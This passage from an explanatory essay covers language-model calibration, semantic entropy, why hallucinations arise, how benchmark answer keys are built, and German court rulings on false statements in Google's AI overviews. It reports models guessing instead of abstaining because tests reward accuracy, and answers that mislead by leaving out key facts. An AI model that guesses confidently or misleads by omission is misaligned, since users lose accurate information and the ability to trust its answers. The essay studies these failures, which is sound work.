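Nobody has yet shown that a probe detects truth rather than something that usually accompanies it. Lawmakers could perhaps avoid this problem by requiring only that a model be confident when it is right, be unsure when it is wrong, and either report its doubts or decline to answer. Confidence is easier to obtain than a truth signal, and some ways of measuring it need no access to the model's activations. But researchers use "confidence" for several quantities, and one can be high while another is low for the same answer.

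### Token probability, P(True) and stated confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that this probability did not match the share of answers that were correct in T5, BART and GPT-2.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues avoided the splitting of token probability among different wordings by asking a second question. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The probability the model gives "(A)" is called P(True). On a set with one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, a model with 52 billion parameters was well calibrated. Models trained further on human ratings looked badly calibrated, as one would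 expect if such training pushes probability towards the best-rated answer. But dividing their token scores by 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed their calibration on three evaluations. This adjustment, called temperature scaling, pulls probabilities closer together without changing their order. With two options, for example, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.83.

Someone using a chatbot usually sees neither number and can only ask the model how sure it is. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests such statements in frontier models, using 200 multiple-choice questions and the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stating 80 per cent costs 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, and lower totals are better. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states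 *c*, the expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when a model's stated confidence equals its probability of being correct, so a model gains nothing by exaggerating or understating its confidence. Two models scored better than the human tester. More reasoning and larger models generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The questions were all in English and multiple-choice, so the results may not carry over to longer answers or conversations.

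Confidence can also be well calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated if it states 80 per cent confidence in every answer. Suppose it gets equal numbers of geography and legal questions, and is right on 95 per cent of the first and 65 per cent of the second. It is still calibrated overall, but it is overconfident on legal questions. A useful measure must also discriminate, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Temperature scaling can't help with that, because it leaves the order of the confidence scores unchanged.

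### Semantic entropy

A model that doesn't know an answer will often give a different one when asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this to measure a model's confidence in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. For example, the cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, but a model given identical instructions sometimes answers "G12C" and sometimes "G12D". The researchers call errors that depend only on the random seed confabulations.

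Their method samples ten answers to a question and sorts them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in one group if the question was about France's capital. In the simplest version, *p_c* is the share of the answers that fall into group *c*, and the semantic entropy is

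$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose ten answers about sotorasib all have different wordings, but six mean G12C, three mean G12D and one names another protein. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If one treated each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 10, about 2.30, and it would still be 2.30 if all ten had meant G12C. These are the values for some other invented sets of ten:

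| Ten sampled answers | Sizes of groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra", in ten wordings | 10 | 0 |
| Three candidate targets for sotorasib | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten different birthdays for an obscure chemist | 1 each | 2.30 |
| "Sydney", from a model whose training text always called it the capital | 10 | 0 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on five sets of questions, using six models, now well out of date, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The measure's average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over wordings. A classifier trained on the models' final activations reached 0.687 and did worse on kinds of question it had not been trained on. Asking each question ten times therefore worked better than reading the activations, although the classifier had only 400 training examples from each set and used only one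 layer.

The grouping can go wrong when answers differ in precision. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" on some attempts and "1 October 1998" on others. Because the year does not imply the day, the method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Longer texts require more steps. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each one into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

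Researchers are still developing the approach. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. The MASK honesty benchmark used a similar working definition of belief, which also required consistent answers. On that reading, low semantic entropy indicates that a model has a belief, but the belief may be false, as in the bottom row of the table.

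### Why imitating true text still produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model trained only on true statements will generally still make some false ones. The four researchers, three of them then at OpenAI, relate generating text to the simpler task of classifying a text as valid or as an error.

Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Any language model can then serve as a classifier, by counting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Test this classifier on a mixture that is half training text, assumed to be free of errors, and half errors picked at random. Then

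$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_class is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the cut-off and how often those texts occur in training. The factor of 2 arises because the model generates each error above the cut-off with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, but each error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test.

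If the training text never mentions a certain chemist, the model has no information about her birthday. If we ignore leap years and the option of not answering, one date is valid and 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. This is wrong only for the valid date, which makes up half the test, so err_class is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. A model choosing dates at random would also be wrong 99.7 per cent of the time.

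A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would give this reply far more often than its training text does. Its δ would therefore be large, and pretraining drives δ towards zero. Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a weak form of calibration, but it concerns how well the model matches the text, not how well its confidence matches the share of correct answers. They stress that the result applies only to pretrained models. A program that answered from a fixed list, used a calculator for arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

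Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. National capitals appear so often in training data that models rarely get them wrong. Models also invent references to books and articles, which the bound doesn't explain, because real titles tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

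The proof assumes that texts are already divided into valid ones and errors. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, points out that an earlier version of the framework had no notion of truth beyond the content of the training documents. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 version allows errors to be falsehoods but assumes that the training text contains none. Real training text contains many, so the true error rate may be higher than the bound. The theory also does not identify which widely repeated statements are false.

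### Why tests reward guessing

Developers could teach a pretrained model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage them from doing so, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

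OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 per cent, and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. Ranking by accuracy therefore puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

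Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" scores zero. An answer with a probability *c* of being right then has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) At 60 per cent confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80 per cent, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should answer. The expected score is zero at 75 per cent. With the same penalty, o4-mini's SimpleQA results would average −2.01 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini's −0.56, though neither model had been told about a penalty.

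In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four leading models of late 2025, all of which now have successors. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The table gives percentages of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using prompts that didn't mention scoring. The figures for wrong answers are the published score without a penalty minus the published score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

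| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer trying to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out. When the researchers put the scoring rule in the prompt, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. This supports their claim about incentives, but the experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show how much those incentives contribute to hallucination in commercial models.

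Even when the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question. With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent, and a negative score means that a model was right on fewer than 75 per cent of the questions it answered. The models may have overestimated their chances, or estimated them correctly and answered anyway.

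### Whether models act on their confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer. The researchers gave models 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each, recorded the probability of the chosen option, and corrected it by temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the models it was better to be safe than sorry.

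GPT-4o answered 63.7 per cent of the questions correctly in the first round. With the fifth option, it abstained on 56.6 per cent, got 30.0 per cent right and got 13.4 per cent wrong. Its confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic. At a confidence of about 77 per cent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. By abstaining, GPT-4o lost more than half of its right answers, while its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only to 69.1 per cent.

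The researchers then used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They chose 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which this preference was much weaker. The model answered all 50 correctly. To get the steering direction, they subtracted the model's average activations on the second group from those on the first. The abstention rate was 28.2 per cent without steering. Adding the direction lowered it to 7.0 per cent, and subtracting the direction raised it to 66.5 per cent.

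This shows that the direction controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence. The researchers chose the two groups partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so the direction may instead represent readiness to abstain. Their estimate that confidence accounts for 67 per cent of the effect has a similar problem, because their measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstain option. The first-round result is only a correlation, but it avoids this circularity because the model did not yet have the option to abstain when they measured its confidence.

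A law or company policy might require a model to answer only above some level of confidence, and Kumaran and colleagues tested instructions of this kind. GPT-4o was too cautious, abstaining about half the time when it was 80 per cent confident and the stated threshold was only 46 per cent. The same instruction hardly affected Gemma until the researchers tried twenty paraphrases and picked the one that worked best. They left a Llama model out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions when given the choice. The same threshold, stated in the same words, would therefore produce quite different behaviour in different models.

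A model's confidence can also help guide its behaviour without reliably indicating whether its answers are true. A probe on Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the corrected probability did about as well, at 0.62. Gekhman and colleagues had found considerably more knowledge in activations than in outputs, but they trained their probe to rank many possible answers to a question, not to judge the one the model had picked. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, stated confidence was worse than the corrected probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped predict when each model would abstain.

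### Well calibrated and still wrong

A perfectly calibrated model that gives a million answers a day at 99 per cent confidence gives 10,000 false ones. If one of those accuses somebody of a crime he didn't commit, the 990,000 correct answers don't lessen the harm to him.

Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy cannot detect errors a model makes every time, including those learned from false training text. In the *Nature* experiment, the models still answered between 9 and 20 per cent of the questions wrongly after comparing two attempts. Unless they misjudged whether their answers agreed, they had made the same mistake twice on these questions. Sampling more answers would catch some of the remaining errors, but not those the model repeats every time. To catch those, someone has to compare the answer with a source outside the model.

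Measuring calibration also requires someone to decide which answers count as correct. If the answer key wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model will look better calibrated on that question if it says "Sydney" with 99 per cent confidence than if it says "Canberra" with the same confidence.

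## Who decides what counts as a true answer

The experiments on probes, steering and calibration all relied on correct answers that people had written down in advance. Even if a model contained a perfect truth signal, people could confirm that it was perfect only by comparing it with what they had established by other means. That is easy for a question like the capital of Australia, but many of the questions people ask chatbots have no agreed answer.

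### Writing the answer key

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) had to define a truthful answer when they wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions about popular misconceptions that other researchers later used to test activation steering. They chose a strict standard, under which a claim is true if it describes "the literal truth about the real world". "Libras have friendly personalities" is false under this standard because it holds only within astrology. They took most of the true answers from Wikipedia or another public source, and they say their standard is similar to those of Wikipedia and scientific articles.

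Models' answers often did not match the wording of the answer key, so graders chose among 13 labels whose scores Lin and colleagues had fixed in advance. "Mostly true" scored 0.9 and "mixed true/false" scored 0.1. An answer counted as truthful if it scored 0.5 or more. Subjective answers scored 0.5 and passed, while self-contradictory answers scored 0.49 and failed. If the threshold had been 0.51, every subjective answer would have counted as untruthful.

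An outside researcher who checked 100 of the questions disagreed with the answer key on seven. Lin and colleagues blamed some of this on haste and reworded 43 questions. Without counting the effect of the rewording, they estimated that people who had read the instructions would dispute 2 to 6 per cent of their verdicts. They doubted that anyone could get the figure below about 0.5 per cent for questions in everyday language.

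The best model of 2021 answered 58 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes TruthfulQA as saturated, meaning that modern models do too well on it for the scores to distinguish between them.

OpenAI's researchers avoided most disputes over answers in SimpleQA by requiring every question to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). A trainer writing questions could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, but could ask in which city. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and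 the researchers kept only questions on which the two agreed.

Even so, when a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, about 3 per cent of those questions turned out to have real problems. Some reputable sources contradict each other. For example, Wikipedia and the History Channel's website give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so its volunteer editors had a large part in deciding what counted as correct.

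Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, later cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. In doing so, they found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. When 1,218 questions were left, they removed 145, or 12 per cent, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. This is far more than 3 per cent, perhaps because they had been favouring questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a question looks very hard by that measure if its answer key is wrong.

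They also replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, they now accept any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022. This change raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions.

### Current scores

Models have improved quickly on these tests. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro. The research organisation Epoch AI now lists a best score of 94 per cent. High scores on a public test should be treated with some caution, though. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page lists one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, as suspected of contamination, which usually means that test questions got into its training data.

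A harder test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its 6,000 questions are drawn from "authoritative academic and industry sources" and cover 42 topics, including law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and declining to answer doesn't change it. At the test's release in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero. In Artificial Analysis' October 2026 edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The two editions use different questions, but the progress is probably real, because the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers most scores.

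Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, and its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Which model is more truthful depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and the company decided this by making one wrong answer cancel one right one.

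### Scoring an answer that makes ten claims

Almost every ordinary chatbot answer makes many claims at once, a problem that short questions avoid. The usual approach is to split the answer into separate claims and check each against a source. Farquhar and colleagues did this with biographies before testing the claims for consistency.

Suppose a model writes a short account of Canberra containing ten claims. Reference works support eight, including that the federal parliament sits there. They contradict the ninth, that Canberra is Australia's largest city. The tenth is that the surveyor who mapped the site had a dog called Bess, and no surviving record mentions a dog.

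| Scoring rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that the sources support | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Share of claims that the sources do not contradict | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| The whole answer must be correct | At least one claim is false | Fail |

Leaving the dog out would give a fourth result, 8 out of 9, or 89 per cent. An encyclopaedia editor would probably use the first rule and delete the dog. The second rule is better for a subject with few written records, where a missing source is weak evidence of error.

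A model can also raise its support score by adding safe claims. Ten more, such as that Canberra has roads, would raise the score from 80 to 90 per cent, but the answer would still give the wrong largest city. Requiring every claim to be correct prevents this but penalises long answers. If each claim independently has a 98 per cent chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has an 82 per cent chance of being entirely correct, and one with fifty claims has only a 36 per cent chance.

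The choice of rule changes the ranking of real models too. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested answers to questions about images. Human annotators listed the essential facts for each question, and an automated judge checked whether the answer covered them and whether it contradicted anything known. Gemini 3 Pro did best on coverage (68.4 per cent), GPT-5 mini on avoiding contradictions (65.1 per cent), and Gemini 2.5 Pro on doing both (46.9 per cent), though the margins were small. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it put the artist's signature inside the painting in white, when it was below the painting in black.

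The judge is itself a language model, and when it flagged a contradiction, human annotators agreed only 63 per cent of the time. A low score may therefore partly reflect the judge's errors.

In professional work, a single error can matter more than any percentage score. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal tasks in which work with one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion, though someone still has to decide which errors are material.

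### How far a standard exists

Corrêa and Mönig's *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) gives truthfulness as an example of a value that is easier to turn into specific requirements than, say, human-centredness. How easy it is depends on the kind of statement.

| Kind of statement | Example | What one can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Canberra is the capital of Australia | Any good reference work |
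| Fact that changes | The name of Australia's prime minister | A source from the right date |
| Disputed science | Aspartame can cause cancer | Evidence that experts read differently |
| Forecast | There is a 70 per cent chance of rain in Canberra tomorrow | The weather after many such forecasts |
| Summary | The report blames the driver | The report |
| Ranking | Melbourne is Australia's best city | A formula, once someone has chosen the criteria |
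| Value judgement | Australia ought to move its capital | No agreed standard, except for any facts it relies on |

SimpleQA covers only settled facts. Wei and colleagues did not let trainers add a date, such as "as of 2023", to questions about changing facts, because they thought this would make the dataset contrived. But many practical questions are about things that change, such as prices, opening hours and laws. Answers to these can still be judged true or false, but only for a given date and often a given place, and users tend to leave both out.

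An answer key on disputed science can only record opinion as it stood when the key was written. In 2021, Lin and colleagues marked as true an answer that the artificial sweetener aspartame was not known to cause any health problems. In 2023, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, on limited evidence. A separate expert committee on food additives reviewed it at the same time and left its acceptable daily intake unchanged. A grader who relied on only one of these bodies could mark a careful answer wrong.

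When a model makes a forecast, there is no correct answer yet to check it against. Later, one can check whether a long series of forecasts was well calibrated, but not whether a single 70 per cent forecast of rain was right.

A summary is judged against its source document, even when the document is wrong. One part of the FACTS tests measures whether a long answer stays within the material supplied. A model that faithfully summarises a mistaken report would score well while repeating the mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on this part (74.2 to 69.0) but lower when both had to answer from memory (63.2 to 76.4), so staying faithful to a source and knowing facts are partly separate abilities.

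A ranking can be checked once somebody has fixed the criteria and their weights. If "best" means having the lowest rents, a statistician can check the ranking, but can't show that rent matters more than the weather. Value judgements leave even less to check, although they often rest on facts. For example, a person might want to move Australia's capital because they wrongly believe Canberra has no airport.

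### True sentences that mislead together

Checking claims one at a time can miss a falsehood that an answer implies but no single sentence states. Suppose a patient asks whether a cold remedy works. The assistant truthfully replies that 90 of the 100 people who took it in a trial recovered within ten days, that a medical journal published the trial, and that pharmacies sell the remedy without a prescription. It doesn't mention that 90 of the 100 people who took a sugar pill also recovered in that time. The answer gets full marks under every rule in the Canberra example, but it misleads the patient into buying a remedy that doesn't work.

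A coverage test like the one in FACTS could catch this, but only if whoever wrote the list of essential facts included the sugar pills. That person needs to know the subject and anticipate how a reader might go wrong. Nobody has written such a list for a new question from a user.

The omission could also serve somebody's interests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) discusses a user's report that ChatGPT recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination. Whatever the cause, the product's name, price and link could all have been correct, in which case a fact-checker would have found no error.

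### The argument against relying on accuracy

The legal scholars Li, Yi and Chen argue that regulators and developers rely too heavily on accuracy. Accuracy, as they use the word, usually means agreement with a predetermined "ground truth" dataset. Truth requires more than this, though philosophers disagree about what else it requires. A dataset may capture what people can verify by observation, but it leaves out justification and context, which matter on several theories of truth. A model can therefore agree closely with the dataset and still combine accurate fragments into a misleading whole. Many answers also express opinions on questions that have no standard answer. These opinions may contain no factual error and still influence people through emphasis, tone, or a false impression of consensus.

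Their most distinctive claim is that improving accuracy can make matters worse, which they call the accuracy paradox. As a model gets better, people trust it more and check it less, so the remaining errors do more damage. Some arithmetic shows when this would happen. If a share *e* of answers is wrong and users check a share *v* of all answers, catching every error they check, the share of errors that slips through is

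$$e\,(1 - v)$$

If 2 per cent of answers are wrong and users check 80 per cent of answers, 0.4 per cent of answers are both wrong and unchecked. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent but users check only 20 per cent, that figure doubles to 0.8 per cent. If users check 20 per cent but the error rate falls to 0.2 per cent, the figure drops to 0.16 per cent. So the paradox is possible, but whether it occurs depends on how quickly people stop checking, which Li, Yi and Chen do not measure. They also cite experiments on AI persuasion, which show that tone and personal tailoring change people's minds, but this is a separate matter from accuracy.

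Accuracy is different from truth because an answer key can be wrong, and this distinction doesn't depend on any unusual theory of truth. But Li, Yi and Chen overstate their case when they claim that greater accuracy makes a model's output only more plausible and no better grounded. They treat predicting tokens well and scoring well on a benchmark as much the same thing. A model can predict tokens well by repeating common errors, but to score higher on SimpleQA it has to give the right date for an obscure event more often, which means stating more truths if the answer key is correct. Li, Yi and Chen accept that accuracy is worth improving and want regulators to add other safeguards, such as having models express uncertainty.

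### Living with imperfect standards

Courts, scientists and journalists judge factual claims without an agreed theory of truth. An English civil court accepts a claim of fact if it is more likely than not. Particle physicists announce a discovery when chance alone would produce a signal at least as strong about once in 3.5 million cases. Newspapers print what their sources confirm and correct it if it proves wrong. All three sometimes make mistakes, but few people conclude that they should stop distinguishing truth from falsehood. One could reasonably hold a chatbot to a similarly imperfect answer key.

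This reply works well for settled facts, dated facts and summaries. An answer key that is wrong 3 per cent of the time is accurate enough to show that a model with 40 per cent accuracy is unreliable, but not to rank two models that score 96 and 97 per cent.

The comparison is weaker for a system that will answer any question, because these institutions choose which questions to settle. A court rules on the dispute in front of it, after both sides have had a chance to present evidence, and it can find a claim unproven. Scientists leave questions open for decades. Newspapers usually label opinion as opinion. SimpleQA is similarly selective and includes only questions with exactly one answer. An assistant responds to whatever the user types, usually within seconds.

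An assistant can show some of this restraint by reporting who concluded what, which anyone can look up. It can say "The WHO's cancer agency calls aspartame possibly carcinogenic, and a food-safety committee has kept its limit on daily intake" rather than "Aspartame is safe", which takes a side in a dispute. The same method works for rankings ("Melbourne came first in this survey") and for moral disagreements. Somebody still has to judge which sources to include, for example that the cancer agency belongs in the answer about aspartame and that a flat-Earth forum doesn't belong in one about geography.

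The way newspapers and courts correct errors is harder to copy for chatbots. A newspaper's readers all see the same article, and an appeal court can read the judgment it is reviewing, but a chatbot may give one person a false answer in private and the next person a different one. Nobody can check every answer, so a provider has to test a sample, and the convenient samples are questions that already have answer keys. Results on those questions are a poor guide to how accurate the model's other answers are. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gets short answers right will also write accurate long ones. In the FACTS tests, xAI's Grok 4 scored 75.3 per cent when it could search the web and 25.7 per cent on questions about images. A provider could truthfully advertise the first figure and still mislead a customer who mostly wants help with photographs.

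## How courts judge false statements made by AI systems

A court judges a single answer that somebody has objected to, whereas a provider can test only a sample of its model's answers. Courts in Germany and the United States have ruled on several false statements that Google's and OpenAI's systems produced about real people and companies. None of the rulings depended on whether the model represents truth.

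On one view, courts are right to judge a published statement without examining what produced it, because truth is a property of the statement. Suppose a newspaper mixes up two files and prints a dentist's name under a photograph of a bank robber. The caption is false even though nobody at the paper believed the dentist had robbed a bank or meant to say so. A court can establish that it is false by reading it and finding out what the dentist did. A judge can treat a language model's sentence the same way, whether or not the model has beliefs or a truth direction.

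### What a defamation claim requires

Defamation law covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. A claim usually requires a statement of fact about an identifiable person or company, and a speaker who published it to someone else. In the United States, the speaker must also have been at fault. These requirements are all awkward to apply to a language model.

Courts decide whether a statement is one of fact by asking how a reasonable reader would take it. The sentence about the capital in the postcard from Sydney wouldn't qualify, because the reader knows it is part of a story. A provider can argue that users likewise know a chatbot's text may be wrong. It is also unclear who the speaker of that text is, since no employee wrote or read it, a user prompted it, and the material may come from other people's websites.

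Fault is harder still, because it can depend on a state of mind. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), American public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to ill will. A private person must show at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

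A German claimant who only wants a false statement stopped doesn't have to prove fault. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, applied this rule to Google.

| Claim | Who must prove truth or falsity | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction in Germany against a damaging statement of fact | The publisher must show that it is true | None |
| Damages in the US, private person | Usually the claimant must show that it is false | At least negligence |
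| Damages in the US, public figure | The claimant must show that it is false | Actual malice |

### Munich: claims that no source had made

The Munich case began in January 2026, when someone searched Google for a publisher's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. Above the ordinary results, Google showed an AI Overview, an automatically generated summary of what its system found on the web. The summary began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the alleged scam and gave advice on what to do. It also connected the shop with companies that, according to a sworn statement, had nothing to do with it. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about somebody else, which didn't mention the publisher.

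The publisher and its subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had written to and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. On 28 May the court ordered Google to stop making eight claims about the publisher and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

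Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Under a 2018 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine has to act only when somebody alerts it to an obvious violation, because it can't check the whole web and people could hardly use the internet without it. LG München I declined to extend this protection to AI overviews. The overview presented its findings in its own words and order, and it contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google could have compared the text with those pages, and people can search the web without overviews. The court added that if Google were not responsible, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, since the linked pages' owners had never made the claims. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

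The court interpreted the overview as an unbiased and reasonable public would understand it. Under German law, the speaker's intention doesn't affect this interpretation, so the philosophical argument that a chatbot cannot really assert anything is irrelevant to what its output means. A statement of fact is one that evidence can show to be right or wrong, while an opinion is neither true nor false. This distinction is close to the correspondence theory of truth.

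Finding out whether the claims were true was less straightforward. These are some of the claims the court considered:

| Claim about the publisher | How the court treated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It has links to the dubious companies | Fact, which a sworn statement denied and Google could not support | Banned |
| It is known for dubious practices | Opinion, based mainly on those false links | Banned |
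| It demands payment from customers who have already paid | Damaging fact, which Google had to prove and could not | Banned |
| It works with a certain debt-collection agency | Fact that does no damage, so the publisher had to disprove it and did not | Allowed |
| It sells subscriptions by dubious means and collects debts | At most a conclusion that readers might draw | Allowed |

Google had produced reviews from customers complaining that they had paid for subscriptions and not received them. The court said that anonymous reviews don't prove that their contents are true. It therefore treated several claims as false because Google hadn't shown them to be true, although no one had shown them to be false and some may be true. The claim about the debt-collection agency had no more evidence in its favour, but the court let it stand because no one had shown it to be false. When there isn't enough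 evidence to settle whether a claim is true, the court's decision depends on which side had to prove its case.

The last row of the table is relevant to answers that mislead by implication. The court found that neither overview made the claim in that row, although the first ends with a warning that comes very close to it. The court added that German law forbids an implied claim only if it is a claim of fact and the reader can hardly avoid inferring it. Under that test, an assistant might well be allowed to describe a trial of a cold remedy without mentioning the sugar pills.

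The court considered the model's lack of belief once, when it weighed the publishers' reputation against Google's freedom of expression. It reasoned that an opinion in the overview deserved less protection because it was "the result of an algorithm" and not anyone's conviction. The judges cited no technical evidence and hardly needed any, since they were asking whether a person held the opinion. Even if researchers proved that language models have beliefs, Google would still not have formed a view about the publishers.

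The ruling was an interim injunction, which a German court can grant on sworn statements without a full trial. It was not yet final when Sonntagsblatt's *Landgericht München* reported it. Google announced an appeal but then settled, according to a report by The Decoder cited in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication. No higher court has therefore reviewed the reasoning.

### Aachen: real proceedings, wrong man

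On 24 September 2026, a regional court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, a part of Google's search where users can ask a model questions and follow-ups. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the claimant was a doctor who had left his post as chief physician and professor at a university hospital at the end of June. On 28 August, a colleague told him that searching for his name with the word "Freistellung" (suspension from duties) produced an answer that attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several labour court cases. All of these concerned another former professor.

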